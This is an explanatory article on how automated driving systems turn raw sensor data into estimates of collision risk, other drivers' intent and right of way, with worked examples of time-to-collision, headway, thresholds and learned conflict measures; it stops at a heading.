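# How self-driving cars infer collision risk, intent and right of way from indirect sensor evidence

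## What do a self-driving car's sensors measure, and what must it infer?

A self-driving car can make a trip, or some defined part of one, with no human driving. Its driving system, which regulators call an automated driving system (ADS), is the hardware and software that drive the car. Such cars already carry passengers on public roads. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver.

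A self-driving car's sensors measure physical quantities, such as the distance to a surface or the colour of a light, but much of what a driver has to know is not a physical quantity. No existing instrument measures whether the car in front is going to brake, or which of two drivers has to wait. The driving system has to infer these things from sensor data, and its inferences can be wrong even when every measurement is accurate.

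A self-driving car is following another car along an ordinary street at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h). Thirty metres ahead, a delivery van is stopped at the kerb, sticking out a little into the lane. The van may be parked for the afternoon, its driver may be unloading parcels, or the driver may be back behind the wheel and about to pull out.

### What each sensor measures

Waymo's current design carries 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones (Waymo, 2024). The microphones mainly detect sirens, and the car gets most of its information about its surroundings from the other three types of sensor.

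A camera measures how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. Software can use this to pick out lane markings, the colour of a traffic light and the van's brake lights. The camera doesn't measure how far the light has travelled, so software has to calculate distance. The review *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists poor distance and speed measurement among the camera's main drawbacks, along with its dependence on light and weather.

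Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance, usually by sending out a laser pulse, timing the echo, and multiplying half the delay by the speed of light (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020, *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*). An echo from the van comes back after 200 billionths of a second. The sensor also records the echo's strength, which falls with the square of the distance. Pulses sent in many directions produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, which shows shape well at close range and thins out further away. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) describes a test car on which an object between 200 and 400 metres away returned about 13 to 15 points on average.

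The sensors differ most in whether they measure speed. Cameras and ordinary lidar do not, so software estimates speed by comparing successive images or scans. Radar sends out radio waves and measures speed from the change in the echo's frequency when they bounce off a moving surface (the Doppler effect). It also works in the dark and in fog, though its picture is coarse and has no colour. A newer type of lidar, called frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar, also uses the Doppler effect to measure speed, but with laser light.

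But a Doppler reading measures only motion along the line between sensor and object. If an object moves at speed v, at an angle θ to that line, the reading is v·cos θ. Suppose the van noses out at 1 metre per second, at 30 degrees to the kerb. From almost directly behind, after subtracting the self-driving car's own motion, the reading is about 0.87 metres per second. A van moving straight along the kerb at 0.87 metres per second would give the same reading. The reading misses the half metre per second of sideways motion that takes the van into the lane. Narasimhan and colleagues show that when a bus crosses in front of the sensor, its front reads as moving away, its rear as approaching, and its middle as standing still.

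Even an object's speed towards or away from the radar can need interpreting. Radar works out this speed from the change in the wave between one pulse and the next, and above a certain limit the reading wraps around to a false value. *RadarOSV* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit as λ/(4NT), where λ is the wavelength, N the number of transmitting antennas that take turns, and T the time between pulses. Adding antennas gives a more detailed picture but lowers the limit. One of the paper's radars, with 12 antennas, could read speeds only up to 3.38 metres per second, so an oncoming car closing at 18.6 metres per second appeared to be moving away at 1.7 metres per second. *RadarOSV* adds a second, less detailed radar with a limit of 23.2 metres per second, and uses a neural network to pick the right speed from several candidates.

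Combining sensors helps for the same reason. In an example from Waymo (2021), a camera detects what looks like a stop sign, and lidar data can show that it is a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus.

### From an echo to an action

The raw data are delays, frequency shifts and pixel brightnesses. In the next step, detection, the software decides which of these come from an object. In radar, a filter compares each echo with the noise around it and keeps the ones that stand out. *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (2023) calls this filter essential for producing radar points, so every radar point has already passed a test. Fang and colleagues gave their network the data from before this filter because it can discard weak echoes from real objects.

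Classification then attaches a label, here "car", with a probability. These probabilities can change sharply from one video frame to the next. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that rates an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one frame and 26% in the next, though a person could not tell the two frames apart. Tracking smooths out some of this variation by linking detections over time, which also lets the system estimate the path, speed and acceleration of the car ahead. It also keeps a record of a vehicle that has disappeared behind a truck.

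The prediction software then estimates where the car ahead will go next. That car may steer around the van, brake behind it or turn off. Waymo describes computing many possible paths for each road user. Finally, the planning software chooses a speed and a path for the self-driving car.

A self-driving car's sensors produce raw data, and everything from detection onward is inference. By this definition, even the distance to a car 15 metres away is inferred, although Li and Ibanez-Guzman rightly call the physical information from lidar highly reliable. They list that information separately from an object's category and its likely behaviour, which is useful because the three can't be checked in the same way. An engineer can check an estimated position against a better instrument and the label "car" by looking, but has no better instrument for checking a prediction of what the driver ahead is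 about to do.

Some developers replace all or part of the chain of separate modules with a single network trained to drive from sensor data. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that separate modules still predominate in deployed cars, but mixed designs are emerging at companies such as Tesla and Wayve. A single network makes the same kinds of inference, but engineers find it harder to trace the source of a wrong one.

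### Scene, situation and indicator

In *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues define a scene as a snapshot of what is physically around the car, including the road, the objects, their positions and speeds, and how they relate to one another. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the safety standard ISO 21448 has since adopted the term. Outside a simulation, a car's version of the scene is always incomplete and partly wrong. For example, Ulbrich and colleagues mention that the perception software of the time could not reliably tell a statue from a pedestrian standing still.

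A situation consists of the parts of the scene that matter to the car's next action, together with goals and rules. For example, suppose a cyclist is riding in a bike lane separated from the road by a physical barrier. The cyclist may not belong to the situation if the car is going straight, but becomes central if the car has to turn right across the bike lane, even though the scene is the same.

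Ullrich and colleagues make a similar point with two photographs, one of a highway and one of a town street, that show about the same amount of free road ahead. The car can simply use that space on the highway, but on the town street school has just let out, a school bus is waiting, and children may step out from between parked cars. The right speed depends on whether it is a weekday or a holiday, which no sensor on the car measures.

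A driving system uses indicators to get from a scene to a situation. An indicator is a quantity that software computes from sensor data and treats as evidence for something the sensors cannot measure. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) separates a human driver's state (drowsiness, for example) from the indicator (how often the driver blinks) and the sensor (a camera). It also shows how an indicator can stop working. A car's speed may be evidence about its driver, but not while cruise control is setting the speed, even though the speed is measured as accurately as before.

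Here are some cues that sensors can supply about the van, and how each fits the three possibilities.

| Cue | Parked | Loading | About to pull out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed is zero | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Hazard lights flashing | Fits | Fits | Fits, if the driver has not yet switched them off |
| Rear doors closed | Fits | Fits, if the driver is at someone's door | Fits |
| Front wheels turned towards the road | Fits, if the driver left them that way | Fits | Fits |
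| Brake lights on | Unlikely | Fits, if the driver has only just stopped | Fits |
| Driver's seat looks empty | Fits | Fits | Unlikely, unless glare hides the driver |

Combining cues narrows the possible explanations. A stopped car is much more likely to pull out if its brake lights are on, its wheels are turned and a figure is visible in the driver's seat. But the same cues also fit a driver who has just stopped and is looking for a house number.

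### Four kinds of fact that sensors do not measure

The car needs to know four kinds of things about this street: events that have not happened yet, other people's intentions, facts that exist by law or convention, and physical things hidden from view. These kinds differ in what could serve as ground truth (an independent record of what was true) and in when that record becomes available.

If the car brakes to avoid a predicted crash with the van, nobody finds out whether they would have crashed a few seconds later. Engineers therefore use calculated substitutes for the missing outcome, such as time-to-collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction.

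The van driver's intent is harder still to determine. In ordinary traffic nobody asks the driver about it afterwards, so engineers usually use what the driver does next as a substitute for ground truth. If the van moves off within a few seconds, they label the earlier frames "about to pull out". But this method can't distinguish a driver who meant to go, noticed the car and waited from one who never meant to move.

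Law and convention determine whether the van may stand there, whether the street is closed further on, and who has right of way (the entitlement to go first) when the car has to cross the centre line to get past. The ground truth is often recorded before the car arrives, in a traffic code or a road authority's closure order. The car's sensors can detect at most a sign or a row of cones, which somebody may have forgotten to put out. Where the rule is a local habit, there may be no written record, and a disputed case may wait months for a court to decide it.

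A car's sensors can't detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van until the car draws level, though a sensor across the street could do so at once. Until then, the car's own data don't show whether the space is occupied or free. Fang and colleagues label every small block of space behind a lidar echo "unknown". They train their network to report no object in hidden blocks, because otherwise it would predict many objects that are not there, and they leave the unknown blocks out of the scoring. This is sensible for training, but a report of "no object" behind the van doesn't mean that the sensors observed empty space.

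The vehicle ahead can hide hazards from a self-driving car's sensors. Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, describes a self-driving car following another vehicle at a safe distance. The vehicle in front changes lanes at the last moment, revealing a broken-down truck. The car had correctly measured a safe gap to the vehicle in front, but that measurement gave no information about the truck.

### False alarms and misses

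A false alarm is a report of something that is absent, and a miss is a failure to report something that is present. Both are common even in data that researchers use as a reference. Fang and colleagues cite a check of one public radar dataset's automatic labels against 50 hand-labelled frames. About a third of what the software marked as pedestrian was something else, and it missed 28% of what was pedestrian.

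Reducing missed hazards tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa, because the software must use some threshold for how much evidence is enough to slow the car. In an invented example, a car meets 1,000 stopped vans, and 50 of them pull out as it arrives. A cautious rule that slows the car whenever it detects someone in the driver's seat might catch 48 of the 50, but also slow the car for 300 vans that stay put. A stricter rule that waits for a turn signal and turned wheels might slow the car for only 10 vans that stay put, but miss 20 that pull out. A miss can lead to a collision, but repeated unnecessary braking also holds up traffic and increases the risk of being hit from behind.

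Changing the detection threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both takes better evidence. Narasimhan and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes the lidar, tested whether several detection programs improved when given Doppler readings, which measure speed directly. They scored each program by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program finds real objects without reporting phantom ones. For moving cars more than 200 metres away, one established program's score rose from 33 to 67 with the Doppler readings. That is a large gain, but the test left out any object with fewer than five lidar points, so the faintest objects could not count as misses.

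### The semantic gap

A system can fail even when it does what its engineers specified, without a false alarm or miss in the usual sense. Burton and colleagues use "semantic gap" to mean the difference between the functions people intended a system to have and those they wrote down. Ullrich and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the difference between what a system was meant to handle and what its makers built it to handle. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes intended, specified and implemented behaviour, and notes that each can diverge from the others.

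Engineers want the car to go round vehicles that are going to stay where they are. Sensors can't measure whether a vehicle will stay, so the engineers might write a rule that the car should go round any vehicle that has stood at the kerb for ten seconds. A van whose driver has just climbed back in satisfies this rule, even though it will probably pull out soon.

Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. Streets are too varied, and change too much, for anyone to describe completely in advance. The systems themselves are complex and hard to predict. They must also make decisions that human drivers used to make, including many that nobody ever had to put into words. Machine learning lets a network learn from examples without a written rule, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only shifts the problem, because engineers must then show that what the network learned matches what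 they intended.

Developers can shrink the gap by restricting the car to mapped districts or fair weather, but this makes the car less useful. They can also close it piece by piece, after something goes wrong. Ullrich and colleagues doubt that this piecemeal method can keep up, because rare cases are so numerous and new ones keep appearing. Self-driving cars have blocked emergency vehicles, got stuck in wet concrete and driven past stopped school buses. Developers responded to the first of these problems with software that recognises sirens, but that software does not help a car avoid wet concrete.

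## How do distances and speeds become an estimate of collision risk?

Traffic engineers invented risk indicators before self-driving cars existed, to measure how dangerous a junction is without waiting for crashes, which are too rare to give a quick answer. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives the example of a group of junctions that average four crashes a year each. Over three years the average junction has 12 crashes, but even if every junction were equally dangerous, most would have between 5 and 19 by chance. It would take 25 years of records to bring most junctions within 20% of the average.

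In *Traffic conflict characteristics-accident potential at intersections*, Perkins and Harris (1968) of General Motors introduced the first formal procedure for recording traffic conflicts, encounters in which two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Observers looked for evasive manoeuvres, which they recognised by brake lights and lane changes (*Traffic conflict technique accident prediction method*). But brake lights are a poor sign of danger, because a cautious driver may brake without needing to and a driver who has noticed nothing doesn't brake at all. In *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, Allen, Shin and Cooper (1978) studied video of collisions and conflicts, found braking inadequate for defining a conflict, and tried seven other definitions.

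Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed measuring danger by time-to-collision (TTC). This replaced an observer's judgement with a calculation from positions and speeds, which a driving system can repeat many times a second on its own sensor data. Engineers have since invented dozens of alternatives. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, compare 43 of them and note that most capture only some aspects of the risk.

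### Four indicators and their assumptions

In the simplest case, one car follows another in the same lane. The gap d is the distance in metres from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. The follower's speed is v₁ and the leader's is v₂, both in metres per second, and the closing speed is v₁ − v₂.

| Indicator | Formula | Unit | Assumption about future motion |
|---|---|---|---|
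| TTC | d / (v₁ − v₂) | s | Both cars keep their present speed and direction |
| Time headway | d / v₁ | s | The follower keeps its speed; the leader's motion plays no part |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Time the second road user enters a shared area, minus time the first one left it | s | None, because both have already passed |
| Required deceleration | (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d) | m/s² | The leader keeps its speed; the follower brakes at once and at a steady rate |

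TTC is defined only when the follower is the faster car. At equal speeds the formula divides by zero, and software reports the TTC as infinite or undefined. The gap must also be measured from bumper to bumper, as Schick (2023) points out in *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data*. If two cars, each 4.5 metres long, have 20 metres of road between them and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, their TTC is 4 seconds. Measuring from centre to centre would give 4.9 seconds.

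Time headway is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. For a given gap and follower speed, it is the same whether the leader is pulling away or braking.

Post-encroachment time (PET) applies where two paths cross, such as at a pedestrian crossing. If a pedestrian steps out of the car's path at 12.0 seconds and the car reaches that spot at 13.2 seconds, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Measuring it requires no prediction, but the result comes too late to warn anyone. PET can also miss a near-collision, because a driver who brakes hard, stops just short of the pedestrian and then moves off again produces a long PET that looks safe. For this reason, Westhofen (2026), in *Criticality Metrics*, an online catalogue that accompanies the review, rates its ability to catch critical encounters as only medium. Software can predict the two times in advance, but only by assuming how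 the car and pedestrian will move.

A car braking at a steady rate a loses a closing speed of Δv over a distance of Δv²/(2a). Setting that distance equal to the gap and solving for a gives the formula for required deceleration in the table. At that deceleration, the follower only just avoids touching the leader. A stricter version, deceleration to safety time, first subtracts a buffer from the gap so that the follower ends up a chosen number of seconds behind. If the leader is travelling at 10 metres per second and the follower at 15, with 20 metres between them, a one-second buffer shortens the gap by 10 metres and doubles the required deceleration.

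### How sensor errors carry through

With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the time to collision (TTC) is 20/5 = 4 seconds. The deceleration required to avoid a collision is 5²/(2 × 20) = 0.625 m/s², which is very gentle braking.

Now suppose the sensors are typically off by 0.5 metres in distance and 1 metre per second in closing speed. If the two errors are independent, the error in TTC is approximately

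√[(δd/Δv)² + (d·δv/Δv²)²] = √[(0.5/5)² + (20·1/5²)²] = √(0.1² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.8 s,

where δd and δv are the errors in distance and speed. Nearly all of it comes from speed. A perfect distance measurement would bring the error down only from 0.81 to 0.80 seconds. The required deceleration fares worse, because its formula squares the closing speed. Its error is about 0.25 m/s², or 40% of the value, against 20% for TTC.

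Some sensors measure speed directly, which matters because speed calculated from positions can be very inaccurate. Suppose ordinary lidar locates the car ahead twice, a tenth of a second apart, with an independent error of half a metre each time. The calculated speed has an error of √2·0.5/0.1, or about 7 metres per second, which is too large to be useful for estimating collision risk. Using positions a full second apart cuts the error to 0.7 metres per second, but the result is an average over that second, so it lags if the car ahead has just braked. Tracking software therefore has to balance noise against delay. Acceleration is even harder to estimate, because the software has to calculate it from changes in these uncertain speeds.

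The problem is worst when two cars travel at almost the same speed. If the true closing speed is half a metre per second and the error is one metre per second, the measured value will often have the wrong sign, and TTC will jump between a number and "undefined" from one reading to the next. *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway* (Mullakkal Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) warns that a controller using such a value would make the car's commands fluctuate too.

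Westhofen and colleagues leave measurement error to future work, but suggest interval arithmetic as one way to handle it, with the software carrying a lowest and a highest value through every step. In the example, a gap of 19.5 to 20.5 metres and a closing speed of 4 to 6 metres per second give a TTC of 3.3 to 5.1 seconds. The range is lopsided because a drop in closing speed changes TTC more than an equal rise does.

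### A correct value that misses the danger

Two cars are travelling 10 metres apart at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Their closing speed is zero, so time to collision (TTC) is undefined and the required deceleration is zero. Time headway is 10/30, or 0.33 seconds.

The leader then brakes at 8 m/s², an emergency stop, and the follower brakes equally hard one second later. During that second the leader slows by 8 m/s and the gap shrinks by ½·8·1² = 4 metres, leaving 6 metres. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 8 m/s and the follower closes the remaining gap in 6/8 = 0.75 seconds. The cars touch 1.75 seconds after the leader began to brake.

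Software can compute time to collision (TTC) perfectly in this case and still miss the danger, which lies in what the car ahead might do next. The formula excludes that by assuming constant speed. Mullakkal Babu and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a car follows another at a distance of one metre and still counts as safe by TTC.

An alarm that goes off when TTC drops below 1.5 seconds would come too late for a human driver here. After the leader has braked for t seconds, the TTC is (10 − 4t²)/(8t), which falls below 1.5 at about 0.68 seconds. A driver who takes one second to respond would start braking at 1.68 seconds, but the follower would already have hit the leader at 1.58 seconds.

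Headway is a better measure of risk here because it measures how long the follower has to start braking after the leader does. Two cars at the same speed, braking equally hard, need the same distance to stop. The follower also travels v₁ times its reaction time before it starts braking, so it avoids a crash only if its reaction time is shorter than its headway, which is a third of a second in this example.

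Another indicator builds the leader's emergency stop into the formula. The potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD) is the gap that would remain once both cars had braked to a standstill:

PICUD = d + v₂²/(2a) − v₁·t − v₁²/(2a),

where a is the braking rate of both cars and t the follower's reaction time. With a one-second reaction, the result is 10 − 30 = −20 metres, and a negative value means a crash. But PICUD is pessimistic. At equal speeds it is negative whenever the headway is shorter than the reaction time, so on a busy motorway it would flag a great many pairs of cars that never come to harm.

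Neither TTC nor headway measures how severe a crash would be. Westhofen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that puts the chance of a death in a two-car collision at about (Δv/31.74)⁴, where Δv here is the change in a car's speed during the impact, in metres per second. If the two cars in the example weigh the same and don't bounce apart, each changes speed by 4 metres per second, and the chance of a death is about 1 in 4,000. If each changed speed by 20 metres per second, the chance would be roughly 1 in 6.

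### Adding direction and acceleration

The formulas so far describe cars in a single lane. At a junction, software has to compare two paths in two dimensions, and its estimate of collision risk depends on how it represents the cars.

Suppose a self-driving car is 30 metres from a crossing point and another car is 26 metres from it on the side road, both travelling at 10 metres per second. The self-driving car will reach the crossing point in 3.0 seconds and the other car in 2.6 seconds. If the software treats each car as a single point, the two never meet and the time to collision (TTC) is infinite. If it treats them as rectangles 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the front of the self-driving car hits the side of the other after about 2.7 seconds. Westhofen and colleagues say the single-point model is a main reason TTC performs poorly at junctions.

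Using rectangles corrects that mistake, but the answer still jumps from a few seconds to infinity when a predicted crash becomes a predicted near miss. The distance of closest encounter doesn't jump in this way. If r is the other car's position relative to the self-driving car and w is its relative velocity, both as two-dimensional vectors, the two cars are closest after −(r·w)/|w|² seconds. In this example, that happens after 2.8 seconds, when their centres are 2.8 metres apart. The method works for any encounter at constant velocity, even if no collision is predicted. However, cars on a two-lane road pass this close to each other all the time, so a small distance alone is weak evidence of danger.

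Straight-line prediction also fails on bends and in turns. An oncoming car on a curve can appear to be heading straight for the self-driving car until it follows the road round. Models that include the rate of turn can correct this error, as long as the driver keeps the steering wheel at a constant angle.

To allow for acceleration, the software finds the moment when the gap reaches zero if both cars keep their present acceleration. Writing Δa for the follower's acceleration minus the leader's, it solves

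½·Δa·t² + Δv·t − d = 0

for the smallest positive t. Schick calls the result modified time-to-collision. In the motorway example, at the instant when the leader starts to brake, Δv is still zero but Δa is 8 m/s². The formula gives √(2·10/8), or 1.58 seconds, while ordinary TTC is still undefined. A moment earlier, before the leader touched the brake, both would have been undefined. The formula also assumes that the acceleration stays constant, so it can go wrong when a driver presses harder or eases off.

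Worst-time-to-collision is the shortest time in which two cars could crash, considering every path they could physically follow. Westhofen rates it close to the maximum for catching critical encounters but low for ruling out harmless ones. It is useful for deciding which moments of a test drive to save for later study, but much less useful for deciding when to brake.

Even a good formula can miss a risk, depending on which vehicles the software applies it to. Mullakkal Babu and colleagues simulated a car cutting in from the next lane, and counted it as the leader only once it had crossed the lane boundary. TTC and PICUD therefore showed no risk until about 2.6 seconds after the car began to move over, when the risk they showed jumped. They also tested a "safety field", which treats each vehicle as the source of a force that weakens with distance. The field registered the cut-in from the start,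 but it also showed the highest risk when two cars passed each other, even when both were in the middle of their lanes.

### Where thresholds come from

Somebody has to decide which values of an indicator count as dangerous. Westhofen's catalogue collects published thresholds, some of which appear here.

| Indicator | Published value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 1, 1.22, 1.5 or 3 s | Separating critical from ordinary encounters |
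| Time headway | 0.9 s in Germany, 1 s in Sweden, 0.4 s in Austria | Fining drivers who follow too closely |
| PET | 1 or 1.5 s | Identifying critical encounters |
| Required deceleration | 3.4 m/s² | Sorting test scenarios |
| Required deceleration | 5 m/s² | Emergency manoeuvres under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping |
| Required deceleration | 6 m/s² | Automatic emergency braking |

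In *Assessing Traffic Safety of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction at Intersections, Mid-Block Crossings and Jaywalking*, Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis trace the 1.5-second threshold for TTC to Swedish research on traffic conflicts in the 1980s. Researchers usually justify it as the time a human driver needs to react. That reasoning doesn't apply directly to a driving system, whose reaction time may be quite different.

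Braking may also prevent a collision in one situation but not in another with the same TTC. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a TTC of 1.5 seconds means a gap of 7.5 metres. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only 1.6 metres, so it can start braking up to 1.2 seconds later and still avoid a collision. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, the gap is 45 metres but the car needs 56, so it is too late to avoid a collision by braking. On ice, where a car may brake at only 1 m/s², it is too late even at 5 m/s.

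Some indicators account for these limits. Time to brake is the time left until full braking can no longer prevent the crash, 1.2 seconds in the first case. The brake threat number is the deceleration the car needs divided by the most it can achieve, so at a value of 1 or more, braking alone will not be enough. The thresholds for both follow from physics, but the software needs an estimate of the road's grip.

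Thresholds also vary with who is involved and where. Orfanou and colleagues list one scheme for pedestrians that requires a TTC above 4 seconds for a safe encounter if the pedestrian goes first, but only 3 seconds if the vehicle does. Another counts an encounter as high-risk if the PET is at most 1.5 seconds and the vehicle is travelling at 48 km/h or more. Orfanou and colleagues conclude that the lack of agreement makes studies hard to compare. A count of "critical encounters" means little unless the study also gives the threshold, since moving it from 1.5 to 3 seconds can change the count even if the traffic stays the same.

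The right threshold also depends on its purpose. Westhofen and colleagues note that one study used a time to brake of 0.4 seconds to decide whether braking was still a workable emergency manoeuvre. The same value would work poorly for filtering a large database of recorded traffic, because it would discard many critical encounters in which the time to brake never fell that low. Thresholds also have to allow for measurement error. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second and a true TTC of 1.5 seconds, the sensor errors assumed earlier produce a TTC error of about 0.3 seconds. An alarm set at exactly 1.5 seconds would then miss nearly half of the cases just below that threshold, so engineers have to set it higher and accept more false alarms.

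### Matching indicators to uses

Westhofen and colleagues argue that engineers should decide what a risk indicator will be used for before choosing one. They list eleven properties to check, such as whether software can compute the indicator while driving, what kinds of encounter it suits, and how often it misses danger or raises false alarms. Software that decides what to record on a test drive has to run live and miss as little danger as possible, but false alarms only waste storage. Software that plans the car's path needs few errors of either kind and has to consider several possible futures. An engineer comparing two designs from recordings needs no prediction, because the recordings already show what happened.

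Engineers then select indicators by elimination. They list and rank the requirements and assess every available indicator against them. Starting with the most important requirement, they discard the indicators that fail each one. If none are left, they relax a requirement or look for more indicators.

The review tries this out on a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, where the aim is to find the most dangerous combinations of starting conditions for later tests. It starts with 43 indicators and removes three that concern pedestrians or cyclists, as well as headway and several others that suit cars following each other. It also removes TTC, time to brake and six related indicators, because a simple motion model may not predict a collision for long enough during the turn. Later steps remove indicators that give only a yes or no, which an optimisation program can't rank, and those that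 don't distinguish a close call from an ordinary pass. Fourteen remain, including PET, required deceleration and several estimates of collision probability.

So TTC, the most widely used indicator, fails for an everyday manoeuvre. Westhofen and colleagues still consider it a good choice for automatic emergency braking on motorways, where one car follows another and motion is often nearly steady, as TTC assumes.

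The method is sensible, but the ratings it uses are weaker. For many of them, the reviewers found no published evidence and relied on their own judgement, and they call for tests on real and simulated data. At least one result looks inconsistent. The reviewers discard TTC in the left-turn example because it is uninformative when the motion model predicts no collision, yet they keep required deceleration, which the review defines as zero in that same case.

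Westhofen and colleagues also note that most indicators measure late symptoms of danger, such as small gaps, high relative speeds and hard braking. Rain, a confusing road layout or a driver breaking a rule can raise the risk well before these symptoms appear. A formula based on distance and speed leaves out these causes, which is one reason some researchers train networks to estimate risk from many cues at once.

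## How can a car say how likely a crash is, and how sure it is?

Time-to-collision (TTC) describes only one possible future, so a driving system has to consider many to estimate how likely a crash is. It can predict where each road user might go and count how often they collide, or it can use a risk score that a network has learned from recorded traffic. The result may look like a probability but not be one. Because real emergencies are so rare, most alarms from even a very accurate detector will be false.

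### Counting collisions in simulated futures

Suppose the self-driving car is approaching the stopped delivery van at 8 metres per second and plans to drive past it. Its prediction software gives three possible paths for the van, each with a probability. The risk calculation then goes like this:

1. Draw a starting position and speed for each vehicle at random, within the range that the sensor errors allow.
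2. Take one of the van's paths and draw the details at random, such as when the van sets off and how fast.
3. Move both vehicles forward in steps of a tenth of a second, with the car following its own plan, and check at each step whether their outlines overlap.
4. If they overlap at any step, count that future as one collision.
5. Repeat many times for each path, then weight each path's share of collisions by the probability of the path.

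Here are some invented results for 1,000 futures per path, under two different plans for the car.

| Van's path | Probability | Collisions if the car keeps to 8 m/s | Collisions if the car slows to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the kerb | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Pulls out slowly | 8% | 50 | 0 |
| Pulls out sharply | 2% | 400 | 50 |

If the car keeps its speed, the collision probability is 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.012, or 1.2%. Slowing down cuts it to 0.1%. The planning software can use these probabilities to compare the two plans, which it could not do with a single time-to-collision (TTC) value.

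Step 4 counts each future only once. Vehicles that collide usually overlap for several time steps in a row, so adding up the probability of overlap at each time step would overestimate the probability of a crash.

### What the percentage depends on

Random variation between runs would typically change the 1.2% by only about 0.06 percentage points. Errors in the probabilities of the paths matter far more. If the van really has a 4% chance of pulling out sharply, not 2%, the collision probability rises to 2%, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

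Estimating a very small probability takes many simulations. If 1,000 simulated futures contain no collisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million futures, unless the software samples dangerous futures more often and gives them less weight to compensate.

The collision probability also depends on how the car responds. In the table, the car sticks to its plan even after the van starts to move. If the simulated car instead brakes as soon as it detects the movement, as it normally would, perhaps none of the slow pull-outs and only 100 of the sharp ones end in a collision, and the probability falls from 1.2% to 0.2%. Both figures can be correct, since the first assumes the car keeps to its plan and the second assumes it brakes. A collision probability therefore means little without assumptions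 about who reacts. It also needs a time limit, because a crash is at least as likely within eight seconds as within three.

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, point out that this approach needs a model of human behaviour that still holds in dangerous situations. Just before a crash, aggressive or inattentive drivers often don't behave as such a model predicts. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, find a related weakness in prediction software. Engineers usually train it to reduce the average error over all recorded traffic, but collisions depend on rare paths that barely affect that average. A lower average error therefore doesn't guarantee a better risk estimate, and a risk calculation that works with one version of the software may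 not work with the next.

### Risk as an unusually small gap

A network could skip the simulated futures and learn directly from recordings of crashes, but very few such recordings exist. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded about two million miles of ordinary driving in the United States in the early 2000s, and its event database contains 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. A label on a whole recording also doesn't show when the danger began. As Li and colleagues note, a frame from several seconds before the impact gets the same label as the impact itself.

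*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) gets around the shortage by learning from ordinary traffic. The method estimates how far apart vehicles normally are in a given context, and treats an unusually small gap as a sign of danger. The context includes the vehicles' speeds and lengths, their relative heading, and the direction of the gap.

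For each context, a statistical model gives a distribution of gaps. Let F(s) be the share of gaps that are smaller than the present gap, s. The chance that n new encounters in the same context would all have larger gaps is

C = (1 − F(s))ⁿ.

Jiao and colleagues call C the conflict probability and n the intensity of the conflict. To score an encounter, the software sets C to one half and solves for n, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − F(s)). A median gap has an n of 1. If only 1% of gaps are smaller, n is about 69, so 69 more encounters of the same kind would have an even chance of including a smaller gap.

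"Risk" in this method therefore means rarity, and the paper states that conflict probability is not collision probability. A gap being the smallest in a thousand does not imply a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, or any other particular chance.

The researchers trained the model on drone footage of lane changes on German highways and tested it on 66 near-crashes from the 100-Car study. They counted the first three seconds of each recording as safe and the three seconds before the closest approach as dangerous. With an alarm threshold of n = 17, the learned measure detected 63 of the near-crashes and raised three false alarms. TTC, with a threshold of 4.2 seconds, detected 62 and raised no false alarms.

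The learned measure was no better than TTC here, but the test suited TTC because 64 of the 66 near-crashes involved the vehicle directly ahead or behind. It is encouraging that a model of German lane changes worked at all on American recordings made more than a decade earlier. However, the researchers chose both thresholds using the same 66 near-crashes, so both results are probably optimistic.

In one of the misses, a car braked because another vehicle was merging in front of it. The model treated the car's deceleration as part of the context, so the estimated risk stayed low, even though this braking was the evasive action that made the event a near-crash.

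The two measures disagreed much more about lane changes. Of the 750 conflicts they identified in 13,364 highway lane changes, both measures found 67, TTC alone found 18 and the learned measure alone found 665. TTC may well have missed some real dangers because it assumes constant speed and direction, but there was no ground truth to show how many of the 665 were dangerous. By the formula, a threshold of 17 picks out the closest 4% of gaps in any context, however safe the traffic is.

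### The same idea with more data

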